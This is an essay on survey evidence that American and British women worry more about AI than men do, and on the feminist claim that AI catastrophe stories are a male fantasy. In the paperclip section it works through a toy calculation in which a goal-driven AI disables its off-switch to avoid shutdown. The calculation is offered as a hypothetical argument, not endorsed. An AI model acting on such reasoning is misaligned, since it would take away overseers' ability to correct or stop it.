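# Gender differences in public worry about AI, and whether AI catastrophe stories are a male fantasy

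## What is being claimed and what the surveys measure

Pollsters in the United States keep finding that women worry about artificial intelligence (AI) more than men do, a pattern that Pew Research Center's *The gender gap in AI* (2026) describes as consistent across its surveys. Yet the fear that machines might escape human control and wipe out humanity has a reputation as a men's story, and some feminist critics call it a male fantasy. How far these two observations conflict depends on what women told pollsters they were worried about, and on which part of the critics' claim a survey could provide evidence about.

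Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work that people do, about as well as they do it. Superintelligence is AI that outperforms people in essentially every domain. *What concerns people about AI?*, a study by Travis M. for the website Clearer Thinking, gave survey participants a similar definition of superintelligence. An AI catastrophe story is an account in which advanced AI escapes human control and kills or permanently disempowers humanity. The term can apply to a novel, a forecast or a technical paper, and it does not imply that the account is true or false.

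That last definition excludes many harmful uses of AI. A dictator who uses AI to watch his subjects has not lost control of it, and neither has a scammer who clones a voice. Many Americans seem to care about the difference. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked them in September which concerned them more, and 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity, while 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing the harm.

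### The four claims inside the thesis

The male-fantasy thesis is that AI catastrophe stories express masculine preoccupations (domination, rivalry, transcendence) rather than a real danger. Kielos-Marçal's *Why men shouldn't control artificial intelligence* (2024), for example, ran under the line that existential anxiety about AI "is just patriarchy's fear of itself". People often group four separate claims under this thesis, and evidence that would settle one can be useless for another.

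The authorship claim is that men produce the AI catastrophe stories. The New Statesman (2023) made it in passing when it described the "largely male" world of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, as preoccupied with AI turning on its creators. We could test this claim by counting how many women work on AI risk, write the papers and sign the open letters.

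The content claim is that the stories project masculine ideas of power onto machines. Counting men and women can't establish this. Testing the claim requires reading the stories and asking whether the domination in them comes from the author's imagination or from an argument that would lead a woman to the same conclusion.

The appeal claim is that the stories convince men more than women. Surveys can help test this if they ask whether people *believe* the story. A question about whether AI makes people uneasy in general is at best an indirect measure of that belief.

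The truth claim is that people should therefore not believe the stories. Whether they should depends on how AI systems behave and whether the arguments about future systems are sound. A story can have male authors, masculine imagery and a mostly male following and still describe a real danger, so a critic who proves the other three claims needs a separate argument for this one.

A poll in which women worry more than men is therefore direct evidence about the appeal claim at most, and the strength of that evidence depends on the survey question.

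### Five questions that get reported as one

Press reports tend to file every poll on the subject under "fear of AI". At least five kinds of question hide behind the phrase.

Questions about general concern don't specify a harm, so someone angry about a data centre's electricity bill and someone expecting the end of the world can give the same answer. Pew Research Center (2026) asks whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. In June 2026, 52% were more concerned, 9% were more excited and 37% were equally both. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released in March, asked how concerned people were about AI, and 80% said very or somewhat concerned. Most of the gap probably comes from the format, because Pew offers an answer for mixed feelings and Quinnipiac does not.

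Other pollsters ask how worried people are about extinction specifically. In April 2023, YouGov asked Americans how concerned they were that AI would end the human race, and 46% were very or somewhat concerned. Quinnipiac's September 2026 figure was 73%, but it asked whether future AI "could potentially threaten human survival", which is an easier thing to be concerned about, so the two numbers are not directly comparable. The word "concerned" is also ambiguous. Some respondents will take it to mean how likely they think extinction is, and others how bad it would be. Since nearly everyone agrees that extinction would be very bad, the second reading pushes the numbers up.

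Judged likelihood is a separate measure, and it comes closest to the evidence needed to test the appeal claim. When YouGov asked about it, 44% thought AI at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, which is close to the share who were concerned about it. The two measures differed more for an "act of God", which 62% thought at least somewhat likely to end humanity but only 42% were concerned about. The gap between groups can also depend on the measure. Adults under 30 were 33 percentage points more likely than those over 64 to be concerned about the human race ending from any cause (62% against 29%), but only 17 points more likely to expect it within a decade (30% against 13%). A gender gap in worry therefore does not necessarily carry over to belief.

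Journalists often blur the line between judging a risk and worrying about it. In September 2026 the research firm Public First asked 2,064 Americans, for Politico, how much risk there was that AI would destroy humanity. According to The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026), 17% thought AI would almost certainly do so, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. Landymore (2026) covered the poll under the headline *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, but a person can judge a risk to be moderate without being terrified. Android Central (2025) made a different mistake. It reported that most Americans think AI will destroy humanity one day, based on a poll in which 61% also thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence. Some respondents may have held both views, since a machine need not be smarter than people to kill them, but that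 is not the usual AI catastrophe story.

Ranking questions ask where AI stands among other threats. In YouGov's 2023 poll, AI came fifth of nine possible causes of extinction by share of people concerned, behind nuclear weapons, world war, a pandemic and climate change. YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) let people pick at most three likely causes, and 55% chose nuclear war. Someone who thinks AI is quite dangerous may not pick it under that limit if they think three other threats are more dangerous. The effect is larger when AI is ranked against ordinary political issues. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reported that 27% of registered voters thought human extinction from AI was likely, while 6% put AI among their top two issues.

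Lastly, surveys measure support for a pause or for regulation, which depends heavily on the alternative offered. The AI Policy Institute (AIPI), a think tank, polled 1,007 likely voters in June 2026. Its *AI Toplines* (2026) reports that they preferred a temporary ban on building more powerful systems to no regulation by 63% to 17%, but preferred mandatory safety measures to the same ban by 66% to 21%. In another item, 84% agreed that losing control of AI is a serious risk and that Congress should deal with it. Because the item combined the two claims, we can't tell how many were agreeing mainly with the second. People can also support slowing AI down without thinking its impact so far has been negative. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll covered by The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, 39% thought AI was having a negative impact on society, while 55% thought slowing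 its development would be a good thing.

Carla, an invented survey respondent, is a hospital receptionist. She expects software to take over half of her job, and last year someone cloned her nephew's voice to ask her mother for money. When asked how she feels about AI, she says she is more concerned than excited. She thinks it very unlikely that AI will ever kill everyone, an idea she associates with films. But when asked how *concerned* she is about that possibility, she says "somewhat", because it would be dreadful and she has grandchildren. She does not list AI among the three most likely causes of extinction. She supports a pause because of her job and the phone call.

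Dan, also invented, is a programmer who uses chatbots all day and enjoys them. He is more excited than concerned about AI. He has also read a good deal about superintelligence, puts the chance of AI ending humanity at one in ten, and ticks "significant risk". He opposes a pause because he thinks other countries would ignore it. Carla scores higher than Dan on general concern and support for a pause, but lower on extinction belief, meaning a person's judgement of how likely AI is to end humanity. If many women answered like Carla and many men like Dan, pollsters would find women more worried about AI *and* men more convinced by AI catastrophe stories, without contradiction. Whether real men and women divide that way is an empirical question. Dan's combination of views is at least plausible, since in YouGov's 2023 poll, 63% of those who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned about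 AI ending humanity, against 37% of those who never used them.

Still, people's worries about different AI issues are related. Travis M. had 403 Americans rate their concern about sixteen issues, from deepfakes to superintelligence, and every pair of issues correlated positively (0.48 on average, where 1 is a perfect correlation). One underlying factor accounted for about half the variation. So someone who worries more about scams probably worries somewhat more about superintelligence too, and a gap in general concern is weak evidence of a gap in extinction worry. The study measured only worry, not whether worriers also judge extinction more likely.

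### How to read a gender gap

A gender gap is the difference, in percentage points, between the shares of women and men who give a particular answer. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 44% of women and 32% of men were very concerned about AI, a gap of 12 points. Percentage points are safer than ratios for comparing questions, because ratios can mislead when the shares are small. In the same poll, 12% of men and 5% of women were not concerned at all. That gap is only 7 points, but men were more than twice as likely to give that answer, while women were about 1.4 times as likely to be very concerned.

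The way a survey recruits respondents can also affect the gender gap it measures. Pew uses a probability panel, recruited by random selection, so it can estimate each member's chance of being sampled. YouGov uses an opt-in panel of volunteers, whom it selects and weights to resemble the population in traits such as age, sex and education. Weighting cannot correct for differences that the weights leave out. For example, if the men who volunteer are unusually keen on technology and the women are not, the measured gap will be biased, and a bigger sample will not remove that bias. If both are equally keen, the bias more or less cancels. Probability panels deserve more trust on this point, but not complete trust, because many people decline to join or drop out. Pew Research Center (2026) reports that 87% of the panel members it approached in February 2026 completed its AI survey, but the cumulative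 response rate, which includes everyone who declined or dropped out at an earlier stage, was 3%.

"Not sure" answers also affect the size of the gender gap, because women often give more of them. In Pew's February survey, 22% of women and 16% of men were unsure how AI would affect them personally. Negative answers came from 33% of women and 27% of men, a gap of 6 points that widens to about 10 if the unsure are excluded. Some pollsters, such as the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026), keep the unsure in the percentages, so readers have to check this before comparing polls. Whether a gap appears, and in which direction, can also depend on which answer is counted. Suppose 30% of each sex think extinction from AI is likely, while 60% of men and 45% of women think it unlikely and the rest are unsure. Both "no gender gap" and "men more sceptical" would then be fair headlines.

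Then there is plain luck in who gets sampled. AIPI's *AI Crosstabs* (2026), the breakdown of its June poll by group, covers 474 men and 533 women. For answers near 50%, the usual 95% margin of error is about 4.5 points for the men and 4.2 for the women. A gap inherits the uncertainty of both groups, so its margin is larger than either:

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 474 + 0.5 × 0.5 / 533) ≈ 0.062

If men and women in the population agreed exactly, a random sample of this size would still show a gap larger than 6.2 points about one time in twenty. A gap in this poll therefore has to exceed roughly 6 points before it can be distinguished from sampling error. For answers near 10%, the threshold is about 3.7 points, because rare answers vary less from sample to sample.

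Weighting further raises the threshold for a gender gap, because counting some respondents more heavily than others makes a sample behave like a smaller one. Annenberg reports a design effect of 1.67 for its summer 2026 survey of 1,320 adults. This multiplies the margin of error by the square root of 1.67, widening it by about 29%, from 2.7 points to 3.5. The same design effect in AIPI's poll would raise the threshold from 6.2 points to 8.

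When a poll has about as many men as women, the margin of error for the gap between them is roughly double the margin for the whole sample. Quinnipiac's March poll had a margin of 3.3 points, including the design effect, so a gender gap had to exceed about 6.6 points to fall outside the margin of error. The 12-point gap in strong concern is well above that. For Pew's survey of 5,119 people, the threshold is about 3 points.

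The threshold applies to one question at a time. If men and women agreed on thirty questions, the gap on one or two would probably still cross it by chance, and those are the ones likely to make the news. A report of "no significant difference" also does not mean that men and women think alike. A 4-point lead for women in a poll the size of AIPI's is compatible with anything from a 10-point lead for women to a 2-point lead for men, even before allowing for weighting.

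## The case that AI catastrophe stories are a male fantasy

Kielos-Marçal's New Statesman essay is the fullest popular statement of the male-fantasy thesis. She observes that science fiction shaped people's ideas of AI long before anyone could sell it, and asks whose stories these were. She opens with a November 2023 conversation in which Elon Musk told Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, about his fear of killer robots. Sunak took comfort from the off-switches he had seen on robots in films.

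### Fear of AI as projection

Her central idea is projection, or attributing to others what is in one's own mind. When Musk describes his existential fear of AI, she writes, "he is talking about himself". She argues that men like him assume a superintelligent machine would do what they would do with its powers, which is conquer everything around them. Her only evidence about Musk's psychology is that the machine he describes resembles him, which would also be true if he were describing a real danger that happened to look familiar.

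Most of Rudra's (2023) essay, *Why are men so scared of robots?*, tries to explain why such men can't picture any other kind of machine. What she calls the patriarchal imagination treats every relationship as one of domination, so AI can only be a servant or a master. If AI is a servant, nobody needs to regulate it and Silicon Valley can carry on. If it is going to become a master, governments should ban it or nearly ban it. Neither position helps a regulator deal with privacy violations, biased decisions and mass surveillance, the risks that she says most experts recognise. This is a fair complaint about a lot of public argument, but it fits Sunak poorly. Rudra mocks his interest in AI at length, yet by her own account he wanted worldwide "guardrails", which means neither leaving AI unregulated nor banning it.

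Kielos-Marçal thinks the same imagination treats technology as a weapon. In the usual picture of human progress, an ape turns into a bearded man, picks up a sharp stick and makes it into a spear. People who think of tools this way, she argues, will fear that machines will do to us what we did to others. She contrasts this view with that of the science-fiction writer Ursula Le Guin, who defined technology as "the active human interface with the material world" and doubted that the spear came first. Kielos-Marçal prefers the account in which women invented sharpened sticks for gathering food and hunters later adapted them.

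Even if the archaeology is right that tools need not be violent, a digging stick does nothing until someone picks it up. People who tell AI catastrophe stories are afraid of a machine that acts on its own. Le Guin's definition fits such a machine poorly, because the human would no longer be the active part.

Finally, she asks why people, "especially men", expect machines to have human-like intelligence when dolphins have sonar and mimosa plants can learn and remember. She answers that the patriarchal imagination compares machines only with us and can see the comparison only as a contest in which one side's gain is the other's loss, and that this is why people fear AI will "replace us". I think she is at least partly right about jobs, because headlines about the end of human teachers can discourage spending on teachers, and whether schools replace them is a political choice.

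She suggests that machine intelligence will probably take a form entirely of its own. This weakens her argument about catastrophe, because a mind that unfamiliar might not care about human life at all, which is one of the usual reasons for thinking AI dangerous.

She faults both the "doomers", who think AI will kill us, and the "boomers", who want its benefits sooner. DAME's *The Unbearable White Maleness of AI* (2023) similarly criticizes men "hollering" over chatbots, whether out of terror or excitement, for assuming that AI is something to conquer or capitulate to. So a man who tells a pollster that AI excites him is not a counterexample to the thesis, because he may hold the half of the picture in which AI is a servant.

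### Villain, hero or dethroned king

Other critics agree that men who talk about AI catastrophe are expressing something about themselves, but disagree about what. Rudra thinks it is the wish to be a superhero. She points to Sunak's lightsaber collection, Musk's ten-second appearance in *Iron Man 2*, and a poem on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's website in which an Oxford don flies off at night in a cape to stop catastrophes. Kielos-Marçal, by contrast, thinks men identify with the monster. The writer Katherine Cross sees the anxieties of powerful men in films such as *Ex Machina*, where a sexualised female robot turns on her master.

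Cave (2020), a Cambridge researcher, argues in the peer-reviewed conference paper *The Problem with Intelligence* that people have long used the idea of intelligence to justify who rules whom. Aristotle held that those who possess reason are natural masters and those who lack it natural slaves, and he thought men had more of it than women. European colonisers revived the argument. Lewis Terman, the psychologist behind the 1916 version of the best-known IQ test, believed that testing would show the dominance of educated white men to be just. In Cave's account, a man who has absorbed this way of thinking and imagines a machine cleverer than himself will conclude that it is entitled to rule him, and so will fear losing his rank.

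Cave uses this to explain a remark by the researcher Kate Crawford, who wrote in 2016 that the loudest voices on the dangers of superintelligence were affluent white men. On Cave's account, intelligence had justified their position, so they had the most to lose. This is a plausible explanation of why such men might find the story gripping. But Aristotle's argument was about the *right* to rule, while AI catastrophe stories are mostly about the ability. A machine that could outmanoeuvre everyone would be dangerous even if we all agreed it had no right to rule. Cave draws no conclusion about whether the fear is justified.

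In *Panic and Privilege*, an excerpt from her 2019 book on the AI researchers she had known, McCorduck (2020) blames the many alarmed books and articles about AI in the mid-2010s on privileged white men who had "always been the smartest one on the block". She also borrows the film critic Laura Mulvey's idea of the male gaze, in which male filmmakers soothe male viewers by keeping the women on screen passive. McCorduck suggests replacing "women" with "AI" in some of Mulvey's sentences, which would then describe men as comfortable with AI as an object and frightened that it might act for itself.

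The substitution works well for the rebellious robots in Cross's films but less well as a diagnosis, since it can't distinguish a man who dreads losing control because he is used to having it from one who thinks an uncontrolled machine would kill people. McCorduck herself has the second kind of worry. She asks who would notice if part of a self-driving car's code went wrong, and recalls the woman an autonomous vehicle killed while she was pushing a bicycle.

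All of these portraits could be accurate for different men. But it bothers me that the same storytellers so easily fit explanations that don't involve gender. Heffernan (2024), in *Orga is not Mecha*, also treats fear of superintelligence as a psychological defence, but she thinks the AI industry can't face its responsibility for environmental and social damage. Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* describes talk of superintelligence as an apparatus of power that benefits the companies building it. The storytellers are mostly men, mostly rich and often in the technology business, so their example supports all of these theories about equally. Choosing between the theories would require cases where they predict different things, such as alarmed women, or alarmed men with no status or money at stake, and none of these critics looks for such cases.

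### Who gets quoted in the newspapers

The closest thing to systematic evidence is a master's dissertation at the London School of Economics, *Sci-Fi-Pilled Male Myth-Making* (Horváthová, 2025). Horváthová searched a newspaper database for British articles on AI as an existential risk published in the six months after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Of 423 results, she kept 196 articles from 33 newspapers, discarding those that mentioned the subject only incidentally. She chose five of these for close reading, stopping when further articles produced no new themes.

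She used critical discourse analysis, a way of studying how language maintains or resists power. In the linguist Norman Fairclough's version, which she followed, the analyst describes a text's wording, asks who produced it and for whom, and then relates it to the wider society. She found alarmist vocabulary, descriptions of machines as having human qualities (one article called for AI to be "loyal") and a tendency to treat technology as a force that nobody controls. The articles repeatedly presented Musk, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton as authorities. All the sources cited in the five articles were men from the global north, and one of the few women mentioned was included because someone had misused her picture.

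That last finding weakly supports the authorship claim, though being quoted in a newspaper is not the same as inventing the story. Horváthová acknowledges that five articles is a small number. She also says she opposed talk of distant AI apocalypses before she began the project, which matters because the method depends so much on the reader's judgement.

A bigger problem is that she had nothing to compare the articles with. One of the five, a Guardian column by the novelist Stephen Marche, rejects the idea of an AI apocalypse, and it too cites only men. If alarmed and sceptical articles both quote men, the pattern may be common to British coverage of AI in general rather than specific to catastrophe stories.

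The dissertation offers even less evidence on the content claim because, as Horváthová noticed, the articles hardly ever explained how AI would destroy humanity. They quoted someone important saying that it might, then moved on to Scottish industry or competition with China. Most of the articles therefore had no catastrophe story to examine for masculine ideas of power.

### Which claims each critic makes

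The table sorts the critics' statements under the four claims. Several critics move between claims within a paragraph, so a few entries are judgement calls.

| Critic | Authorship | Content | Appeal | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kielos-Marçal | Implied: "whose plots are these?" | Her main claim: men project domination onto machines | "Especially men" expect human-like machine minds | Implied; she doesn't argue that superintelligence would be safe |
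| Rudra | Sunak, Musk, Bostrom and a largely male movement | About the hero more than the machine | "Many geeky men" acquire a superhero complex | Calls the threat close to fantasy, but allows that it may be legitimate |
| DAME | White male pundits and technology leaders | AI as something to conquer or submit to | Men seem "particularly susceptible" to the idea of AI | Denies that AI is about to get away from us |
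| Cave | Accepts Crawford's remark about affluent white men | People equate intelligence with a right to dominate | Others "might be less concerned" | No claim |
| McCorduck | Privileged white men; "very few women" | AI as an object that must not become a subject | No claim about the public | Treats the alarm as panic, but expects AI to cause other problems |
| Horváthová | Only male sources in five articles | Fear and domination shape the discourse | Leaves audiences to future research | Treats the risk as a myth, without testing it |

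The content column is the fullest, and the truth column is the weakest because most of these writers spend little time on whether a superintelligent machine could escape control. They explain where the fear comes from, then advise us to attend to something else.

### The paperclip objection

The content claim is strongest against stories like *The Terminator*, in which a machine becomes self-aware and makes war on its makers. It is weaker against Bostrom's paperclip story, which Kielos-Marçal herself retells. In that story, an AI given the task of making paperclips improves itself and eventually destroys civilisation and covers the Earth with paperclips, because that is how to make as many as possible.

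A toy calculation with invented numbers shows the reasoning. Suppose that a machine's only goal is to make paperclips, and that it will make a million if nobody interferes. There is some probability *p* that people will switch it off before it starts. It could disable the switch first, at the cost of the time it takes to make 1,000 paperclips. Its expected output is then:

- if it leaves the switch alone: (1 − *p*) × 1,000,000
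- if it disables the switch: 999,000

The machine does better by disabling the switch whenever *p* is above 0.1%. The calculation has no term for anger, pride or a wish to rule, and a woman who accepted the assumptions would get the same answer as a man. The machine takes control from people because control is useful for making paperclips, as it would be for almost any other goal.

Kielos-Marçal grants most of this. She finds it interesting that the robots in our current nightmares are "not motivated by desire or violence" and don't really intend to kill us. But the projection argument depends on the machine wanting power. The machine in the story she chose has no such desire, so it is hard to see how it can be a portrait of Musk, who she says wants to conquer and dominate.

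Critics who are not writing as feminists make the argument too. In *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating*, the psychologist Steven Pinker (2015) wrote that AI dystopias "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence". He finds it telling that so few technology prophets imagine AI developing "along female lines", able to solve problems and uninterested in dominating anyone. Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* ties the drive for dominance to testosterone, citing male elephants that fight for rank while the females live in cooperative groups. The article argues that AI has no survival instinct because it never went through natural selection, and that its intelligence "can serve whatever goals we set for it".

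That last point is also a premise of the paperclip story. If intelligence will serve any goal, it will serve a badly chosen one, and the machine in the calculation protects its switch without any instinct for survival. Pinker seems to have seen this, because he answers the worry about a machine that tramples human safety in pursuit of a single goal with a different argument, one that doesn't involve alpha males. He says that progress in AI is slow and that engineers will have plenty of time to add safeguards. This may or may not be right, though the part about slow progress has held up badly since 2015.

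None of this makes the paperclip story true. The story assumes the machine counts nothing except paperclips, and its conclusion depends almost entirely on that assumption. Suppose its builders had managed to make it treat tampering with the switch as a loss of 500,000 paperclips. Disabling the switch would then be worth 499,000, and the machine would leave it alone unless it calculated that a shutdown was more likely than not. Whether real systems will resemble the first machine or the second depends on how people train them.

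### Whether the optimiser is itself a masculine idea

A feminist critic can reply that the objection only moves the masculinity into the idea of a mind that wants one thing, calculates perfectly and treats the rest of the world as raw material. On this view, the optimiser looks like the old ideal of the man of reason with his conscience removed. Kielos-Marçal hints at this when she describes the paperclip machine as completely rational and also completely insane. According to Cave's history, philosophers treated reason as something men had more of, and later Europeans used it to justify mastering nature and the people they placed closer to nature. Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues (2021) don't mention gender in making their case in *How AI Fails Us*, but they object that the dominant vision of AI "misconstrues intelligence as autonomous rather than social and relational".

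I think this reply is better than the original projection argument because it applies to the version of the story that people working on the problem take seriously. How much it shows depends on what the critic means by it.

She might mean that intelligence is social, so nothing could become very capable without learning to live with others. That would be a serious objection to the paperclip story, because it would mean the machine could never exist. The claim would need evidence, though, and skilled con artists count against it, since they are highly social and very good at using people. Men and women could also assess this objection in the same way.

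Or she might mean only that the picture has a masculine history, in which case engineers could still build a machine to match it. A system trained to push a single number as high as possible is closer to the optimiser than to a person with friends and a conscience. Siddarth and colleagues call the dominant vision dangerous as well as mistaken, though the danger they have in mind is that it concentrates power in an engineering elite. Kielos-Marçal reminds her readers that people made these machines and fed them data from their own minds. If those minds are as preoccupied with domination as she thinks, some of that preoccupation may end up in the machines, and a critic who called the fear a projection would then have a reason to share it.

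*Super-Frankenstein and the Masculine Imaginary* concludes outright that AI catastrophe stories are a male fantasy, but it is a hoax. Boghossian, Lindsay and Pluckrose wrote it under a made-up name to show that journals would accept fashionable nonsense. The paper argues that masculine programming makes AI inherently dangerous and that straight white men fear AI because they expect it to subordinate them as they have subordinated others. It had passed a first round of review at *Feminist Theory* but had not been accepted when the three published their account of the hoax. It shouldn't count as a scholarly statement of the thesis, though its argument about programming is no weaker for having been made insincerely.

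### What the thesis predicts about women

Polls can do little to refute the thesis, because none of the critics discussed here makes a firm prediction about how women in the general public will answer a survey. McCorduck's remark that very few women "took this up the same way" is about who published alarmed books and articles. DAME's line about susceptible men is about being impressed by chatbots. Kielos-Marçal's "especially men" refers to the expectation of human-like minds, and when she describes the fear of machines she writes "we". Her argument allows for women being frightened too, since they grow up with the same films and the same picture of the spear. Polls that find women worried therefore don't contradict her, but a poll showing more frightened men would have given her only weak support.

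Some critics even give reasons to expect women to worry *more* about AI in general, because on their view women have more to fear from AI as it is now. In the New York Times article *Artificial Intelligence's White Guy Problem*, Crawford called existential warnings a distraction from the sexism and racism already present in algorithms. She suggested that the biggest threat to affluent white men was perhaps "an artificially intelligent apex predator", while for people who already face bias "the threats are here". Collinson, Hall and colleagues similarly complain in *The Impact of Men's Domination of AI and Deepfake Technology* that talk of machines taking over leaves out how men's power over AI affects the safety of women and girls online.

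Cave comes closest to making a prediction. He writes that people outside the white male elite "might be less concerned" about superintelligent machines because people who claim to be superior already oppress them. This is hedged, but it is specifically about superintelligence, and a survey could provide evidence against it. Comparing all women with all men would be a crude test, because Cave's elite consists of men whose claim to superior intelligence has kept them in a privileged position, and most men who answer a national poll don't belong to it.

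## The case that women's greater worry refutes the claim

None of those critics promised that women would be calm about AI. People who doubt the male-fantasy thesis still have a quick argument from the polls:

1. If AI catastrophe stories answered to masculine needs, men would fear AI more than women do.
2. Women fear AI more than men do.
3. So the stories don't answer to masculine needs, and the thesis is false.

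The logic is valid, so a defender of the thesis has to reject line 1 or line 2. Line 2 seems well supported, because American pollsters keep getting that result. But the argument works only if "fear AI" means the same thing in both lines. In line 1 it has to mean fear of the catastrophe in the stories, while in line 2 it usually means general concern, with no particular harm named.

### The reply about "nerdy white men"

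The clearest published version of the argument is a short comment on a slightly different claim, in *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* (Moss and Sleegers, 2023). Moss and Sleegers studied objections to a one-sentence statement by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. The statement called for making the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In an earlier survey by Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, 59% of people agreed with it and 26% disagreed. When Moss and Sleegers asked a new sample to explain their answers, 36% of those who disagreed said that other problems mattered more.

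They warned that people may not know their own reasons. A reader commented that he suspected people really ask themselves whether anyone like them is worried. Since "nerdy white men" did most of the talking about AI risk, he thought the cause needed other messengers. A co-author replied that this seemed to conflict with the evidence. Rethink Priorities had found no gender difference of the kind he had in mind, and women were more supportive than men of pausing and regulating AI and more inclined to expect harm from it.

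The author allowed that questions about narrower attitudes might show other differences. The reply is a good answer to anyone who assumes that women have lost interest, but it doesn't quite refute the reader's idea. Comparing women with men can't show what women would have thought if they had heard the warning from someone else. Suppose that 60% of women and 50% of men expect harm from AI after years of hearing about it mostly from men, and that 70% of women would have expected it if half the messengers had been women. A pollster would find women 10 points more likely than men to expect harm, even though the choice of messengers had lowered the women's figure by 10 points. To detect that effect, researchers would have to show people the same warning under a man's or a woman's name, chosen at random. The author suggested an experiment like this and thought it would be easy to run.

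The reply addressed a reader's worry that male messengers put women off, so using it against the male-fantasy thesis takes a further step. The thesis is mostly about why men tell the story and what they put into it. Evidence that women aren't put off is therefore relevant, at most, to the claim about the story's appeal.

### How large the gap in general concern is

Pew Research Center's February 2026 survey of 5,119 American adults is probably the best recent evidence for line 2. Asked what effect AI would have on society over the next 20 years, 43% of women and 36% of men expected a negative one, while 11% of women and 22% of men expected a positive one. More women than men also thought AI was advancing too quickly (68% against 58%). All three gaps are well above the survey's 3-point threshold for sampling error.

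Still, 58% of men think AI is moving too fast, so line 2 compares two groups in which most people are worried.

The British figures are similar. For King's College London's *AI and the Future of Work* (2026), the polling company Opinium surveyed 2,000 people aged 16 and over in April. Women disagreed that AI is positive for humanity by 44% to 18%, and men by 35% to 30%. The researchers also surveyed 1,000 university students, and 52% of the men agreed with the statement, compared with 38% or 39% of the women (the report's text and chart give different figures). Female students were therefore more likely than men in the general public to think AI is good for humanity, so being a student seems to matter about as much as sex does.

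The gap also predates the recent warnings about AI. Pew Research Center's *U.S. women more concerned than men about some AI developments* draws on a survey of 10,260 adults in November 2021, a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT. In that survey, 13% of women and 22% of men felt more excited than concerned about AI in daily life, and a gender difference remained after Pew controlled for party, education, race and ethnicity. Those women can't have been responding to the newspaper stories about extinction that followed ChatGPT, though they may have seen films about AI catastrophe.

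Of the same women, 42% thought technology as a whole had had a mostly positive effect on society, compared with 54% of men. The cause of the gap is therefore unlikely to be specific to AI, let alone to AI catastrophe stories. Caltech's *New study examines gender differences in perceptions of artificial intelligence risk* points to people's willingness to take risks and their exposure to harm.

Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) breaks down Pew's latest survey, from June 2026, by age and not by sex, but the totals still limit how many men can have been excited. Only 9% of adults were more excited than concerned. Men are about half the adult population, so even if no women were excited, the share among men can't have been much above 19%, compared with 22% in 2021. Men's enthusiasm has therefore fallen, and it may have fallen a good deal further,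 since some women presumably were excited.

### More enthusiastic men

Part of the gender gap comes from men's optimism rather than women's pessimism. The table compares the gap in positive answers with the gap in negative answers on five questions, in per cent or percentage points. For the King's College London items, "positive" means agreeing with the statement and "negative" means disagreeing.

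| Question | Positive: men | Positive: women | Gap | Negative: men | Negative: women | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's effect on society (Pew) | 22 | 11 | 11 | 36 | 43 | 7 |
| AI's effect on me personally (Pew) | 29 | 17 | 12 | 27 | 33 | 6 |
| AI is positive for humanity (King's) | 30 | 18 | 12 | 35 | 44 | 9 |
| AI is positive for the UK (King's) | 33 | 23 | 10 | 29 | 34 | 5 |
| AI will improve my life (King's) | 32 | 22 | 10 | 34 | 41 | 7 |

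In every row, men and women differ more in their positive answers than in their negative ones. The contrast is sharpest among people with strong views. King's College London found that nearly equal shares of women (18%) and men (17%) strongly disagreed that AI is positive for humanity, while 9% of men and 3% of women strongly agreed.

On Pew's question about society, women's share of positive answers was 11 points lower than men's, and their share of negative answers was 7 points higher. If women simply held men's views shifted slightly towards gloom, we should expect roughly the reverse. We can see this by treating men's answers as a bell curve that runs from positive, through mixed and unsure, to negative. Sliding the whole curve towards the negative end until the two gaps add up to 18 points, as they do in Pew's results, would lower positive answers by about 7 points and raise negative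 ones by about 11, because more people sit near the border between mixed and negative than near the one between positive and mixed. The bell curve is an assumption, but it illustrates why the shortage of female enthusiasts needs its own explanation.

The pattern doesn't hold among the British students, whose gap on the humanity question was 14 points on both sides. It also doesn't hold among parents of children under 30 when they considered how AI might affect their children's careers, where the gap was 13 points on both sides. In that group, 56% of mothers and 43% of fathers were worried, while 9% of mothers and 22% of fathers were excited.

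Women's lower familiarity with AI can't explain much of the difference either. According to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI* (2026), 55% of men and 41% of women had heard or read a lot about AI. Of those who had heard a lot, 20% expected AI to have a positive effect on society, compared with 13% of those who had heard a little. Multiplying the 14-point difference in familiarity by the 7-point difference in optimism accounts for about 1 point of the 11-point gap between men and women.

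The refutation's premise that "women fear AI more" is therefore a loose summary of the evidence. Women do give more negative answers, but the larger difference is that fewer of them are hopeful. Some writers think that attitude is sensible. Salon (2025) objects to asking why women aren't as excited as men, because the question assumes the rapid spread of new AI tools is progress. *There's a Reason Women Aren't Swooning Over AI Like Men Are* goes further, applying the word "fantasy" to the optimists and saying that women can't help seeing the cracks in technology companies' promises. In King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026), Elena Simperl, who directs the King's Institute for Artificial Intelligence, instead took women's caution as a reason for the industry to ask whom it is designing for.

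Most of this fits the male-fantasy thesis. Kielos-Marçal counted the excited "boomers" as part of the same masculine picture as the frightened "doomers", so she would roughly expect more men than women to be enthusiasts. But that difference would also be easy to explain without her theory, for example if men expect to gain more from AI.

### Beyond Britain and the United States

Poushter, Fagan and Corichi (2025) make the widest comparison in *How People Around the World View AI*. It covers the United States and 24 other countries, where interviewers questioned 28,333 adults between January and April 2025. They write in the overview that women are more likely than men to be mainly concerned about AI in "many countries", but the Pew Research Center chapter on the subject, *Concern and excitement about AI*, has only "some countries". The chapter's example is the United Kingdom, where 47% of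 women and 32% of men were more concerned than excited.

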